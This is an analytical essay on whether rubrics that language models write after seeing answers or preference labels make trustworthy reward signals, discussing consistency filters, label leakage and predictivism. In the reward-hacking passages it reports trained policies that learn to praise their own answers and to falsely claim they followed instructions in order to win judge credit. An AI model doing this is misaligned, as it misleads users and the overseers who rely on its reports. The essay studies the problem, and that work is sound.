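# Can evaluation criteria written after seeing the answers be trusted as reward signals?

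## What are criteria written after the answers, and what would it mean to trust them?

A rubric is a list of written criteria, often with weights, for scoring an answer. Developers of language models use rubrics to compute rewards, the numbers that steer a model towards some answers and away from others during training. Usually a language model writes the criteria, and in many systems it does so after reading the answers to be compared. In some systems, its input also includes which answer people preferred.

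Writing criteria after reading two answers is useful because the writer knows where the answers differ and can aim the criteria at those differences. But a writer who also knows which answer won can pick out whatever features the winner has and present them as a standard. Such a rubric will match the verdict however arbitrary the verdict was, and a model trained on it will learn the arbitrary part too.

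### From preferences to rewards

The model in training is the policy. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a typical loop: the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, a second model scores each of them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Their algorithm, which much of the work on rubric rewards shares, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It turns the scores $R_1, \dots, R_G$ of the answers to one prompt into "advantages",

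$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from a fixed copy of the model. In the form that Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

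where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, KL measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from the copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

GRPO subtracts the mean score, so a criterion that all 16 answers meet raises every score equally and has no effect on the policy. A criterion affects the policy only if some answers meet it and others don't, and the obvious way to find such criteria is to read the answers.

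For arithmetic or code, a program can compute the reward by checking the result. No program can check whether an explanation is good, so developers often start from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the preferred one. The label need not come from a person. For the science and medical prompts in *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two existing reward models rank the answers. The label also carries little information. If a judge has marked two answers criterion by criterion, the marks determine the winner, but *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can work out from the winner alone which criteria either answer met.

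In an invented example, a prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, suitable for a ten-year-old. Answer A explains in 50 words that sunlight mixes many colours and that air scatters the blue part more than the red, much as a post in a pond throws back small ripples while big waves roll past. Answer B takes 200 words, contains no comparison, and claims that the sky reflects the sea. The label marks A as preferred. A meets all three of the following criteria, and B meets none: "explains that air scatters blue light more", "is under 80 words" and "uses an everyday comparison". Any one of them, or all three together, might be the reason for the preference.

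Answer C separates them because it is short and vivid but wrong: "The sky is a thin blue shell around the Earth, like the skin of a blueberry."

To turn a rubric into a number, a judge (the language model that applies the rubric) decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. With $c_j(x,y)$ equal to 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and with $w_j$ as the weight of that criterion, the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

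$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7 and optional ones at 0.3. The table shows two scores for each of the three sky answers, one with equal weights and one with scattering as essential and the other two criteria as optional.

| | A (short, right, comparison) | B (long, wrong) | C (short, wrong, comparison) |
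|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that air scatters blue light more | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is under 80 words | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses an everyday comparison | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score, equal weights | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Score, weights 1.0, 0.3 and 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

A scores 1 and B scores 0 whatever the weights, so the labelled pair doesn't help us choose them. But the weights can change how other answers rank. A long, correct answer without a comparison would score 0.33 under equal weights and lose to the blueberry answer, but it would score 0.63 under the unequal weights and win.

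The formula has variants. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights for faults, and an answer earns the credit by avoiding the fault. Some systems give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark. Others have the judge compare two answers on each criterion. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses comparative marks from −2 to 2 and takes their weighted average, which gives a preference between the two answers but no absolute score for either.

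Whatever the formula, the reward is only a proxy for quality, and a policy can raise it without giving better answers. This is reward hacking. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, cite policies that learn to praise themselves. An answer opens by saying that the advice that follows is the most relevant, and the judge gives it credit for relevance. To measure the problem, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had three stronger models grade the same answers against the same rubrics. The scores from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply, while those from the stronger models rose much less and levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also tracked the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. On the medical questions, the weighted share of these criteria that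 all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. When the policy was trained with a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

### What the writer of the criteria has read

Criteria can be written at several points in this process. *The Rules of the Game*, a survey of the field by Liu, Jin and colleagues, sorts methods by what the writer of the criteria gets to read. We need to separate four cases to address the question of trust.

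The writer may see only the prompt. The template in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for instance, instructs a model to break the prompt into criteria that a judge can check one at a time and that still distinguish between broadly acceptable answers. Every answer faces the same standard, which nobody could have adjusted to favor one of them. For the sky question, a writer who knows some physics would probably arrive at scattering, and the child's age might suggest a comparison. Nothing in the prompt suggests 80 words. The writer has to guess which requirements will separate the answers, though, and may produce a list that is correct but doesn't separate them.

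Extra material can help the rubric writer guess. When Gunjal and colleagues gave the writer a reference answer as well as the prompt, the policy trained on the resulting rubrics scored 35.9% on questions from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians. A policy trained on rubrics written without the reference answer scored 32.0%. However, the reference was not one of the answers being compared, so the writer still had no information about those answers.

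In the next case the writer reads both answers but does not know the label. These are pair-conditioned criteria, and label-blind ones. Jia and colleagues have a model list the differences between two answers and then write weighted criteria for that pair. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, also write criteria from differences, and warn that a shallow difference such as length can turn into a criterion that sounds perfectly reasonable. "Is under 80 words" would be one. The limit works because it falls somewhere between 50 and 200, and only a reader of the two answers would know to put it there. Still, a label-blind writer has to decide whether the shorter answer is the better one, and can get that wrong. (The term has a stricter use as well. For Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, "label-blind" means that the writer sees neither the label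 nor the answers.)

A writer who knows that A is labeled the better answer doesn't have to decide which way each difference between A and B should count, only how to phrase it as a virtue of A. Had the label marked B, the same writer could have asked for "a full explanation" and "a link to something the child has seen". Label-aware criteria are still common. OpenRubrics, for example, gets its criteria by contrasting preferred with rejected answers. The prompt in *MatrixReward* (2026) is an intermediate case, since it includes four answers in order of quality and a note that the ranking is "guidance, not ground truth".

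Finally, criteria can come from the policy's own answers during training. The method of Rezaei and colleagues compares these answers with those from an earlier or untrained version of the model. The rubric can then catch faults that did not exist when training began, such as self-praise. However, the policy being graded supplies the material for its criteria, and that material changes after every update.

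How the criteria are used matters as much as when they are written. Jia and colleagues and Chen and colleagues apply them to the pair of answers they were written from, so anything in those two answers that influenced the criteria also influences the verdict. OpenRubrics instead uses the criteria to train a rubric writer, a model that later receives only a new prompt. This model cannot fit its criteria to answers it has not been given, and knowledge of one pair's label cannot leak into the verdict on another. It can still learn habits from the training pairs. If the preferred answers in those pairs tended to be short, the model may include brevity in its criteria for every prompt.

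Liu and Wang raise this worry and have some evidence for it. They compared generated rubrics with ones that experts had written from the prompt alone, using F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of expert criteria a rubric recovers with the share of its own criteria that match an expert's. Their own rubric generator, trained on rubrics written without seeing any answers, scored 32.1 on chat prompts and 46.3 on prompts with explicit instructions. The better of two generators trained on contrasts between answers scored 23.6 and 34.9. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the generators also differed in their underlying models, and comparing them with rubrics written from the prompt alone favours a generator trained on rubrics written that way.

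### Three meanings of trust

The weakest test of a rubric is whether it reproduces a known label. A judge gets the rubric and the pair of answers it was written from, and the rubric passes if the judge picks the preferred answer. Many developers use this test as a consistency filter and discard rubrics that fail. The filter catches criteria that favor the wrong answer or that the judge cannot apply. In the sky example, all three criteria pass, separately and in any combination, so the filter would keep a rubric that rewarded only brevity and the use of a comparison.

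A stronger demand is that the criteria predict preferences that played no part in writing, choosing or revising them. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the usual measure. Number the pairs from 1 to $n$, and let $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ be the scores that the preferred answer and the other answer of pair $i$ get under the rubric. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\#\{\,i : s_i^+ > s_i^-\,\}}{n},$$

which is the share of pairs where the preferred answer scores strictly higher. Suppose a new pair sets A against C and people prefer A. The scattering criterion gets it right. The other two leave a tie, and a tie counts as a miss.

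The formula doesn't specify where the $n$ pairs come from. If they include the pairs the criteria were written from, a high figure may only be the first kind of success counted many times. The right test also depends on what is being evaluated. A fixed rubric for one prompt can be tested on new answers to that prompt, but a rubric writer must be tested on new prompts. If a system writes new criteria for every pair, as Jia and colleagues' system does, no rubric is applied to more than one pair, so the accuracy figure measures the procedure for writing criteria rather than any particular rubric.

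The most demanding sense of trust is that the scores stay accurate while a policy trains to raise them. Held-out pairs cannot test this, because they contain answers already collected, and training moves the policy towards new ones. Of the pairwise rubric-based reward models that Liu and Wang tested, Rubric-ARM predicted preferences best. But when they trained a policy on its judgments with GRPO, the policy's average on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 77.0 to 73.8. The policy had learned to claim that it followed the instructions, which it did explicitly in 56 of its 541 answers, compared with one for the model before training.

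The judge in that case was susceptible to flattery, but even a good judge does not fix a rubric that leaves things out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with a stronger judge, evaluators who used the rubrics preferred the trained policy, while those without them preferred the model it started from. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, looked for this problem without training anything. They took answers to 105 HealthBench questions, had a model edit each answer just enough to satisfy every criterion in a generated rubric, and checked whether the answer now met more of the physicians' criteria. Edits based on rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B produced no improvement, and those based on rubrics from the stronger Opus-5 produced a small one. Edits that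 made answers fail the generated rubrics substantially lowered scores on the physicians' criteria. This suggests that such rubrics are more useful for detecting when an answer has got worse than for teaching a policy to improve, although a single edit is a much milder form of pressure than thousands of training steps. The models wrote these rubrics from the questions alone, so an edit can satisfy a rubric without improving the answer even when the rubric's writer has never seen an answer.

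## What does a rubric show when it reproduces the preference it was written to explain?

The consistency filter appeals to developers who have generated thousands of rubrics from labelled pairs, because it gives them an easy way to discard bad rubrics using labels they already have. But the more often useless rubrics also pass, the weaker the evidence that a passing rubric is good.

### From a labelled pair to a rubric

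Liu and colleagues built the OpenRubrics dataset from existing collections of prompts and answers. In UltraFeedback, each prompt comes with several scored answers, and they took the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. GPT-4.1-Mini read the prompt and the two answers, which were labelled "chosen" and "rejected". It first copied out the prompt's explicit requirements as "hard rules", then listed concrete reasons why the chosen answer was better. Finally, it turned each reason into a general "principle", because its instructions ruled out criteria that mention particular facts, names or topics.

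The middle step assumes the label is correct, because the writer has to explain why the chosen answer is better and has no chance to disagree.

Next comes the filter. A judge receives the rubric and the answers, and its accuracy has to reach a threshold:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\#\{\text{pairs where the judge agrees with the label}\}}{\#\{\text{pairs}\}} \geq 0.5.$$

With two answers there is only one pair, so the judge has to get it right. The procedure also allows longer lists of answers, sorted from best to worst. Four answers make six pairs, and the judge needs only three correct verdicts, which it would reach 66% of the time by tossing a coin for each pair. Liu and colleagues then drop the pairs that the judge still gets wrong. Every pair in the finished dataset agrees with its rubric by construction, so that agreement is no evidence for the rubrics.

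In the description of the method, one model both writes and checks the rubrics, which would let it approve its own misreadings. In the listed settings, however, the judge is a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a diagnosis step before the rubric is written. A model assesses each answer separately, on dimensions such as factual accuracy and conciseness, and must quote a passage from the answer and a requirement from the prompt for each finding. A large model then turns the two diagnoses into a short rubric. Its instructions forbid it to assume from any label which answer is better, but its output template has a field for the expected winner, already filled in with "A", beside a field for the winner the rubric predicts. If the preferred answer always came first, the model had the label after all. The rubric is then tested the same way, on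 the same single pair. Rubrics that pass are used to train a rubric generator, which is later given two new answers without a label.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the idea to image generation and editing. A model that can read both text and images gets a labelled pair and writes five candidate rubrics explaining the preference. A separate judging step checks each rubric. Those that fail are revised up to a fixed number of times and discarded if they never pass. The paper describes this check as "a weak safeguard" against a model reinforcing its own errors. A language model then merges the rubrics that pass, across all the pairs, into one rubric for the whole task. Merging may well be a stricter test than the check, since a criterion that fits only one pair has little use in a rubric for thousands.

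### How often would a useless rubric pass?

Suppose a rubric gives the judge no help at all, and the judge picks an answer at random. The rubric passes half the time. If a developer tries five such rubrics on a pair, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{31}{32} \approx 97\%.$$

So a developer could find a "verified" rubric for nearly every pair in the dataset without having a single informative one.

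The filter can still help sort individual rubrics. Suppose half the candidates are good and pass 90% of the time, while the other half are useless and pass 50% of the time. Then 64% of those that pass are good, a modest improvement on half. Writing five candidates side by side leaves that figure unchanged, because each still gets one check, but revising the failures lowers it. If every failed rubric gets three more attempts, each as good as a fresh draw of the same kind, useless rubrics pass 94% of the time and good ones almost always, so only 52% of those that pass are good. Revisions might turn a bad rubric into a good one, but a revision made to get past the filter could equally well add whatever feature the winning answer happens to have.

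The 97% depends on two assumptions, and neither is likely to hold exactly. The first is that a judge given a useless rubric chooses between the two answers at random. In practice it will usually use its own opinion, so if it can pick the preferred answer 80% of the time without a rubric, about 80% of useless rubrics will pass. Pairing the best answer with the worst, as OpenRubrics does with UltraFeedback, probably raises that figure. The order of the answers can also matter. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, the preferences of judges without a rubric shifted by 30.2 to 34.6 points when the two images were swapped. If the preferred image were always in the position the judge favours, useless rubrics would pass more than half the time.

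The other assumption is that the five results are independent. They may not be, because all five rubrics go to the same judge and concern the same pair. A judge that consistently favors one answer may pass all five or fail all five, in which case five attempts are no better than one. For a judge that is right half the time, the chance that at least one rubric passes is therefore between 50% and 97%.

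Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, provide data on both points. They had two small models, Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, write rubrics with both answers in view but without the label. Judges trained from the same models then assessed the pairs with and without the rubrics. For each pair, Kawabata and Sugawara measured how much the rubric changed the probability that the judge assigned to the correct label:

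$$\Delta = p(\text{label} \mid \text{answers, rubric}) - p(\text{label} \mid \text{answers}).$$

Most of the differences in accuracy were close to zero. On 300 difficult pairs, the Tulu3 judge picked the preferred answer 48.3% of the time with a randomly chosen rubric and 50.3% of the time with none. The Qwen3 judge did so 62.4% and 61.0% of the time. A consistency filter on these pairs would therefore have approved an empty rubric about as often as a randomly chosen one. The pairs come from RM-Bench, a test that sets plainly written good answers against worse ones with a more attractive style, which is why the weaker judge's accuracy was close to chance. Chance would be a poor estimate of its accuracy on easy pairs.

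The remedy for blank pages is to compare each rubric with no rubric, and Kawabata and Sugawara do this when they prepare training data. Let $m_\emptyset$ be the judge's margin without a rubric, meaning the log-probability of the labelled winner minus that of the other answer, and let $m(r)$ be the margin with rubric $r$. They count a rubric as helpful if

$$m(r) > \max(0, m_\emptyset),$$

so that the judge ends up on the right answer and favours it more strongly than before. A misleading rubric satisfies $m(r) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)$: the judge ends up on the wrong answer, and further from the right one than it started. A blank page is neither.

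They sampled 16 rubrics per pair, with up to five further rounds if they had not found both a helpful rubric, which led the model to the preferred answer, and a misleading one, which led it to the rejected answer. They found both kinds for 4,903 of 5,000 pairs (98%) when Tulu3-8B did the writing and judging, and for 4,648 (93%) when Qwen3-8B did. If someone had reversed every label, a search of this kind would still have found a passing rubric for almost every pair. These are small models with up to 96 attempts per pair, and a stronger judge is presumably harder to sway. But the result suggests that a rubric's success on its own pair is weak evidence of whether the label was right, or of why people preferred the winner.

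### Criteria that describe the winner

Doing better than no rubric is not enough if the rubric gives away which answer was preferred, a problem called label leakage. In the sky example, the preferred answer compares light to ripples meeting a post in a pond. The criterion "mentions ripples in a pond" fits that answer and hardly any other, so a judge can apply it without considering whether the explanation is any good. The criterion would pass the consistency filter and probably produce a large margin as well.

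Researchers met the problem earlier in explanations that models write for their own outputs. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, scored an explanation by how much it helped an observer, itself a model, to predict what another model had answered. An explanation can do well on such a test just by giving the answer away. They therefore checked whether the observer could predict the answer from the explanation alone, without seeing the question, and divided the examples into a leaking group $L$ and a non-leaking group $N$. If $a_i$ is 1 when the observer predicts correctly from question and explanation, and $b_i$ is 1 when it does so from the question alone, the adjusted score is

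$$\mathrm{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname{mean}_{i \in L}(a_i - b_i) + \operatorname{mean}_{i \in N}(a_i - b_i)\right].$$

Weighting the leaking and non-leaking groups equally keeps leaking explanations from dominating the average. If 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 don't raise it, the plain average gain is 24 points and the adjusted gain is 15.

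The method doesn't transfer directly to rubrics. "Mentions ripples in a pond" doesn't reveal whether the winner is A or B until the judge looks at the answers, so a check on the rubric alone would find no leak. A later measure, *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2023), comes closer. It compares an explanation with a "vacuous" one that merely restates the question and answer as a sentence, and counts only the information the explanation adds. The equivalent for rubrics would compare each one with a bare list of the winner's features.

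OpenRubrics tries to prevent leakage by banning topic-specific criteria. The ban would remove any criterion about the pond, but it would also remove "explains that air scatters blue light more", the criterion that best captures what makes the answer right. That would leave something like "gives an accurate explanation", which the judge would have to know the physics to apply. "Is concise" and "uses an everyday comparison" are abstract enough to stay, although either might have nothing to do with why people preferred the answer.

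An example from CDRRM shows how hard it is to tell legitimate criteria from descriptions of the preferred answer. The prompt asks for an executive summary of a marketing company's website. The preferred answer is a single paragraph, and the rejected one is a long report with headings and lists that stops mid-sentence. The generated rubric has two hard rules: the summary must not break off, and it must not contain structural elements, such as headings, that nobody requested. The first rule would be sensible for almost any executive summary, but the second would penalise plenty of good ones, and the only obvious reason for it is that the rejected answer had headings. Checking the rubric against this pair can't reveal that difference, because both rules favour the preferred answer.

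A rubric writer that never sees the preference label can still put its own verdict into the rubric. In an example from Kawabata and Sugawara, two answers to an arithmetic problem give 72 and 120, and 72 is correct. Qwen3-8B, which had seen both answers, wrote a criterion for whether the answer gives 72 or an incorrect value such as 120. The judge can apply it without doing any arithmetic. This is reasonable if the writer has solved the problem correctly, and a reference solution would do the same job. If the writer had made a mistake, the criterion would have looked just as authoritative, and the rubric would have passed the error on to the judge without giving the judge a standard for catching it.

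### Better rubrics, or better verdicts?

The strongest evidence in *C2* that rubric quality matters comes from the same 300 difficult pairs. For each pair, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics and had GPT-5 grade them from 1 to 5. They counted grades 4 and 5 as high quality and 1 and 2 as low, and kept only pairs with at least one rubric of each kind. The table shows how often each judge then picked the preferred answer, in per cent. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the average of the high and low figures.

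| Judge trained from | No rubric | Random rubric | High-quality rubric | Low-quality rubric | Average of high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 39.6 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 62.0 |

Kawabata and Sugawara asked whether judges ignore rubrics or respond to them, and these figures show that they respond. The figures do not establish that the high-quality rubrics contain better standards, because of how GPT-5 assigned the grades. GPT-5 saw the prompt, both answers and the rubric, but not the label. Its scale gives a 5 to a rubric that would reliably lead an evaluator to the correct judgment, and a 1 to a rubric that would lead to an incorrect one. To use that scale, GPT-5 had to work out which answer was better and then check which one the rubric favoured. Whenever it got the winner right, a high grade partly means that the rubric favours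 the preferred answer.

This selection alone could account for the whole gain of 8 points for one judge and nearly 14 for the other. If the rubrics had no merit and pushed the judge towards one answer or the other at random, a grader who knows the winner could still sort them into those that push the right way and those that push the wrong way. Accuracy would rise with the first group and fall with the second, and the two would average out to roughly the accuracy without a rubric. The table fits this closely, with averages of 49.1 against 50.3 and 62.0 against 61.0. Real differences in quality could produce the same pattern, so the figures don't show that selection explains the whole gain.

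A developer who uses such a system also won't have GPT-5 sorting the rubrics, and so should expect the accuracy of the random rubric, which was about the same as with no rubric.

One pair of example rubrics suggests that the grades reward questions that contain the solution. In the puzzle, a plate rests on an apple, someone carries the plate from the kitchen to the dining room, and the user asks where the apple is. The rubric graded 4 checks whether the answer says that the apple did not move with the plate and avoids suggesting that it is in the dining room. The rubric graded 1 checks whether the answer accurately explains the apple's final location, gives the initial and final positions of both objects, and avoids harmful or false information about them. The second rubric's questions don't indicate where the apple is. The analysis before them does place it in the kitchen, but wrongly leaves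 it under the plate. The first rubric is therefore more useful to a judge that can't solve the puzzle.

A grader who saw the prompt and the rubric but neither answer could not sort rubrics by which answer they favor. A simpler check would be to apply the high-quality rubrics to fresh answers to the same prompts. Kawabata and Sugawara made one assessment that depends less on the verdict. After training a rubric writer (described below), they annotated 80 of its rubrics and 80 from the untrained model without knowing which were which. The rubrics themselves improved, with the share that had no errors rising from 35.0% to 52.5% and the share that relied only on vague questions falling from 33.8% to 5.0%. However, the number of rubrics with requirements beyond the scope of the prompt rose from 10 to 15 out of 80. Kawabata and Sugawara attribute this to the writer's training to sharpen the difference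 between answers. The numbers are small, but one would expect this error from a writer rewarded for separating two particular answers, and "is under 80 words" would be an example of it.

### A judge that can refuse the rubric

Because misleading rubrics do so much damage, Kawabata and Sugawara trained the judge, which they call a verifier, to reject them. From each batch of sampled rubrics, they kept the one with the strongest helpful effect and the one with the strongest misleading effect. They used these pairs to train the rubric writer to produce the helpful kind. The verifier had to label each rubric "helpful" or "misleading" before choosing an answer. In training, 60% of its reward depended on choosing the preferred answer, 30% on labeling the rubric correctly and 10% on the format. In use, if the verifier labels a rubric misleading, it compares the two answers again without a rubric.

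This makes the system much less sensitive to bad rubrics. When the mix changed from 90% high-quality rubrics to 90% low-quality ones, the ordinary Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the trained verifier's fell only from 76% to 70%. With Tulu3, the ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 53% to 39%, and the verifier's from 51% to 46%. The Tulu3 verifier did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when most rubrics were good, perhaps because it rejected some that would have helped.

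Still, the verifier does not test the rubric independently. The rubrics in its training data are labelled helpful or misleading according to which answer they pushed the base model towards. Its instructions tell it to imagine an ideal answer first and compare the rubric with that, and they define a misleading rubric partly as one that would lead to the wrong choice. A verifier that already favours one answer can follow these instructions by rejecting any rubric that favours the other. The rubric would then count only when it agreed with the verifier or when the verifier was undecided. This may be good for accuracy, but it means that the written criteria do not fully explain the verdicts.

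The trained system was still more accurate than judges trained on the same preference labels without rubrics. On four benchmarks of labelled answers, none used in training, it averaged 58.3% with Tulu3 and 78.5% with Qwen3, compared with 55.0% and 74.7% for those judges. The judges remained less accurate on RewardBench, the benchmark where Kawabata and Sugawara gave them extra attempts and a majority vote to match the system's computation. Replacing the verifier with an ordinary judge while keeping the trained writer lowered average accuracy on three of the benchmarks by 1.8 and 2.3 points. Replacing the trained writer with an untrained one lowered it by 1.2 and 1.5 points, so the verifier's ability to reject rubrics contributed slightly more than the writer's training.

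### The defence from new prompts

Defenders of OpenRubrics can accept nearly all of this. They can argue that the filter only cleans up training data. The trained rubric writer is given a new prompt without either answer, so it has no winner to describe. If the training rubrics only restated the labels, training on them should not help with new prompts. Yet the trained 8B system of Liu and colleagues averages 70.1 across ten sets of test pairs, while the untuned base model, which also writes a rubric and judges by it, averages 57.7.

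This is a good reply, and it changes the evidence from reproducing known preferences to predicting new ones. It also has a statistical basis, because quirks that vary from pair to pair tend to cancel out over many training pairs, though shared ones such as brevity do not.

However, the 12.4 points are harder to attribute to good criteria, partly because training changed the judge as well as the writer. More than half of the average gain also comes from two of the ten test sets, both parts of RewardBench 2. The score rises from 8.1 to 34.4 on the one that tests precise instructions, and from 44.0 to 82.2 on the other. The two commercial models that Liu and colleagues used to write and filter the training data average 71.3 on the same tests, only slightly more than the 8B system trained on their output. A small model that had only learned to imitate larger ones would score about the same, even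 if contrasting the answers and filtering the rubrics had contributed nothing.

Separating these influences would require training runs with the same prompts, models and number of rubrics. The rubric writer would see only the prompt in one run, the prompt and both answers in another, and the label as well in a third. Each would be run with and without the filter. Liu and colleagues do not report such runs for OpenRubrics, and the comparisons available from other systems are partial.

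The most direct evidence comes from CDRRM. An untuned 8B judge averages 76.4% accuracy on three benchmarks without a rubric. Its accuracy rises to 79.0% with a rubric generator trained on rubrics that the large model wrote in one step, and to 85.8% with one trained on rubrics from the separate diagnoses. Most of the last increase comes from RM-Bench, where accuracy rises from 75.0% to 86.1%. So comparing the answers carefully seems to matter much more than just having a rubric. The experiment varies how the writer prepared but not whether it knew the label, and it includes no run without the filter. Accuracy is 85.6% when the generator is trained on 1,000 examples and 86.0% when it is trained on 12,000. If so few examples are enough, the training probably teaches the model to inspect answers in ways it was already largely capable of, such as checking for broken-off sentences.

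Liu and colleagues also took rubric data produced by earlier methods such as OpenRubrics, deleted some of the criteria at random and retrained the reward model. Validation accuracy started at 95.65% and never fell by more than 0.42 points. They conclude that many of the criteria are redundant, which is plausible, since most rubrics in the data had at least seven. But accuracy would also hold steady if the trained judge made little use of the criteria and instead predicted directly which answer people prefer.

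*RubricRM* (2026) trains models on the same preference data with either a teacher model's rubric-based evaluations or the labels alone. In text-to-image generation, the models trained on labels alone score 3.3 to 5.1 points lower at the smaller model size and 1.9 to 3.9 points lower at the larger. The rubrics therefore add information that the labels lack, but it could be the teacher's general knowledge of what makes a good image rather than the reasons behind these particular preferences.

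The other comparison keeps the judge the same and changes the source of the rubric. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, rubrics written without preference examples reduced the effect of swapping two images only slightly, from 30.2–34.6 points to 27.8–31.6. Rubrics written with human guidance reduced it to 8.9–10.3. Human preferences evidently contributed something that the model's own criteria did not. Accuracy on labelled pairs also rose, by 1.7 to 6.3 points over the same judges without rubrics. These gains come from applying one merged rubric to new images, so they are better evidence for the criteria than any number of correct results on the pairs used to write them.

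## Why might evidence count for less when a hypothesis was built to fit it?

If two rubrics agree with the same labels but only one writer had seen those labels, that writer's rubric may seem to deserve less trust. It isn't obvious why, since both rubrics fit the labels equally well. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the nineteenth century. They call it accommodation when a theorist builds a theory to fit some evidence, and prediction when a theory fits evidence it wasn't built to fit. Predictivists hold that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it.

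The debate also applies to rubrics if we treat a rubric as a hypothesis about what makes one answer better than another, the label as the evidence, and the procedure for writing criteria as the method used to produce the hypothesis.

### Whewell against Mill and Keynes

In 1819 the physicist Augustin Fresnel entered a French Academy competition with an essay arguing that light is a wave. Barnes recounts in *The Paradox of Predictivism* that one of the judges, Poisson, showed that Fresnel's theory implied something that looked absurd, a bright spot at the centre of a small round disc's shadow. Another scientist, Arago, looked for the spot and found it. Supporters of the rival particle theory could also explain the spot, but only afterwards. The philosopher John Worrall notes that they suggested suitable "diffracting forces" might account for it.

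Many people feel that the spot supported the wave theory more strongly than the particle theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) attributes one reason to the Cambridge polymath William Whewell, who argued that luck could not explain a successful prediction of something surprising, so the theory behind it had to be true. John Stuart Mill disagreed. He thought such successes were well suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientists should care about them.

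John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in 1921 and explained why prediction seems to add more support than it does. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it, while someone who proposes it afterwards may have only the fit. A hypothesis proposed first therefore often has more support in total, but the extra support comes from that other reason, so a mere guess gains nothing from being made before the data were seen.

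In the sky example, physics supports the criterion "explains that air scatters blue light more", whether or not its writer has seen the label. The criterion "is under 80 words" has little support except that the preferred answer was short. On Keynes's view, a developer should ask what other support a criterion has, regardless of when its writer learned the label.

### New to the world or new to the writer

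Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, two well-known defenders of prediction, counted evidence as novel only if nobody knew of it when the theory was proposed. Under this standard, called temporal novelty, how much a fact supports a theory depends on when the fact was discovered. If a theory appears on a Tuesday, a fact discovered on Wednesday supports it more than the same fact discovered on Monday.

In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed looking instead at how the theorist built the theory. His example was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had long known to shift in a way Newton's theory did not explain. On Zahar's account, Einstein did not use this fact to construct general relativity, so the theory could still predict it. Worrall developed the idea, which philosophers now call use novelty. Evidence is use-novel for a theory if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it.

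Use novelty is harder to verify than a date. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, note that scholars still dispute the Mercury case. They also imagine a scientist who secretly collects results, fits her theory to them, and then publicly "predicts" them. Most people would call this a serious deception, which makes sense only if prediction is worth more than accommodation.

The definition of novelty matters a great deal for rubrics. Developers usually write rubrics for preference pairs that already have labels, so almost no label is temporally novel. But an existing label can still be use-novel if the rubric writer hasn't seen it, although the two answers are not use-novel because the writer has seen them.

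Developers also have an advantage over historians, because they can read the instructions that the writer received. They should do so, because instructions can give away the label, as the CDRRM template does by including the expected winner. But reading the instructions can miss two other sources of influence. The language model may have seen the pair during its own training, and a consistency filter uses the label to decide which rubrics to keep, so the label shapes the final collection even if no writer ever saw it.

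Many philosophers are suspicious of use novelty because it makes a theory's standing depend on its author's biography. Barnes calls this dependence "biographicalism". The same objection can be made about rubrics. If a writer who knows the label and one who doesn't produce identical rubrics, the two copies will have the same effect on every answer when used with the same judge, so neither can be the better standard.

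Strong predictivists nevertheless hold that prediction matters in itself. Weak predictivists hold that it is a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or a theory without ad hoc adjustments. They can accept that the two copies are equally good. But until we know how good the copies are, how each writer arrived at the text may be evidence of its quality.

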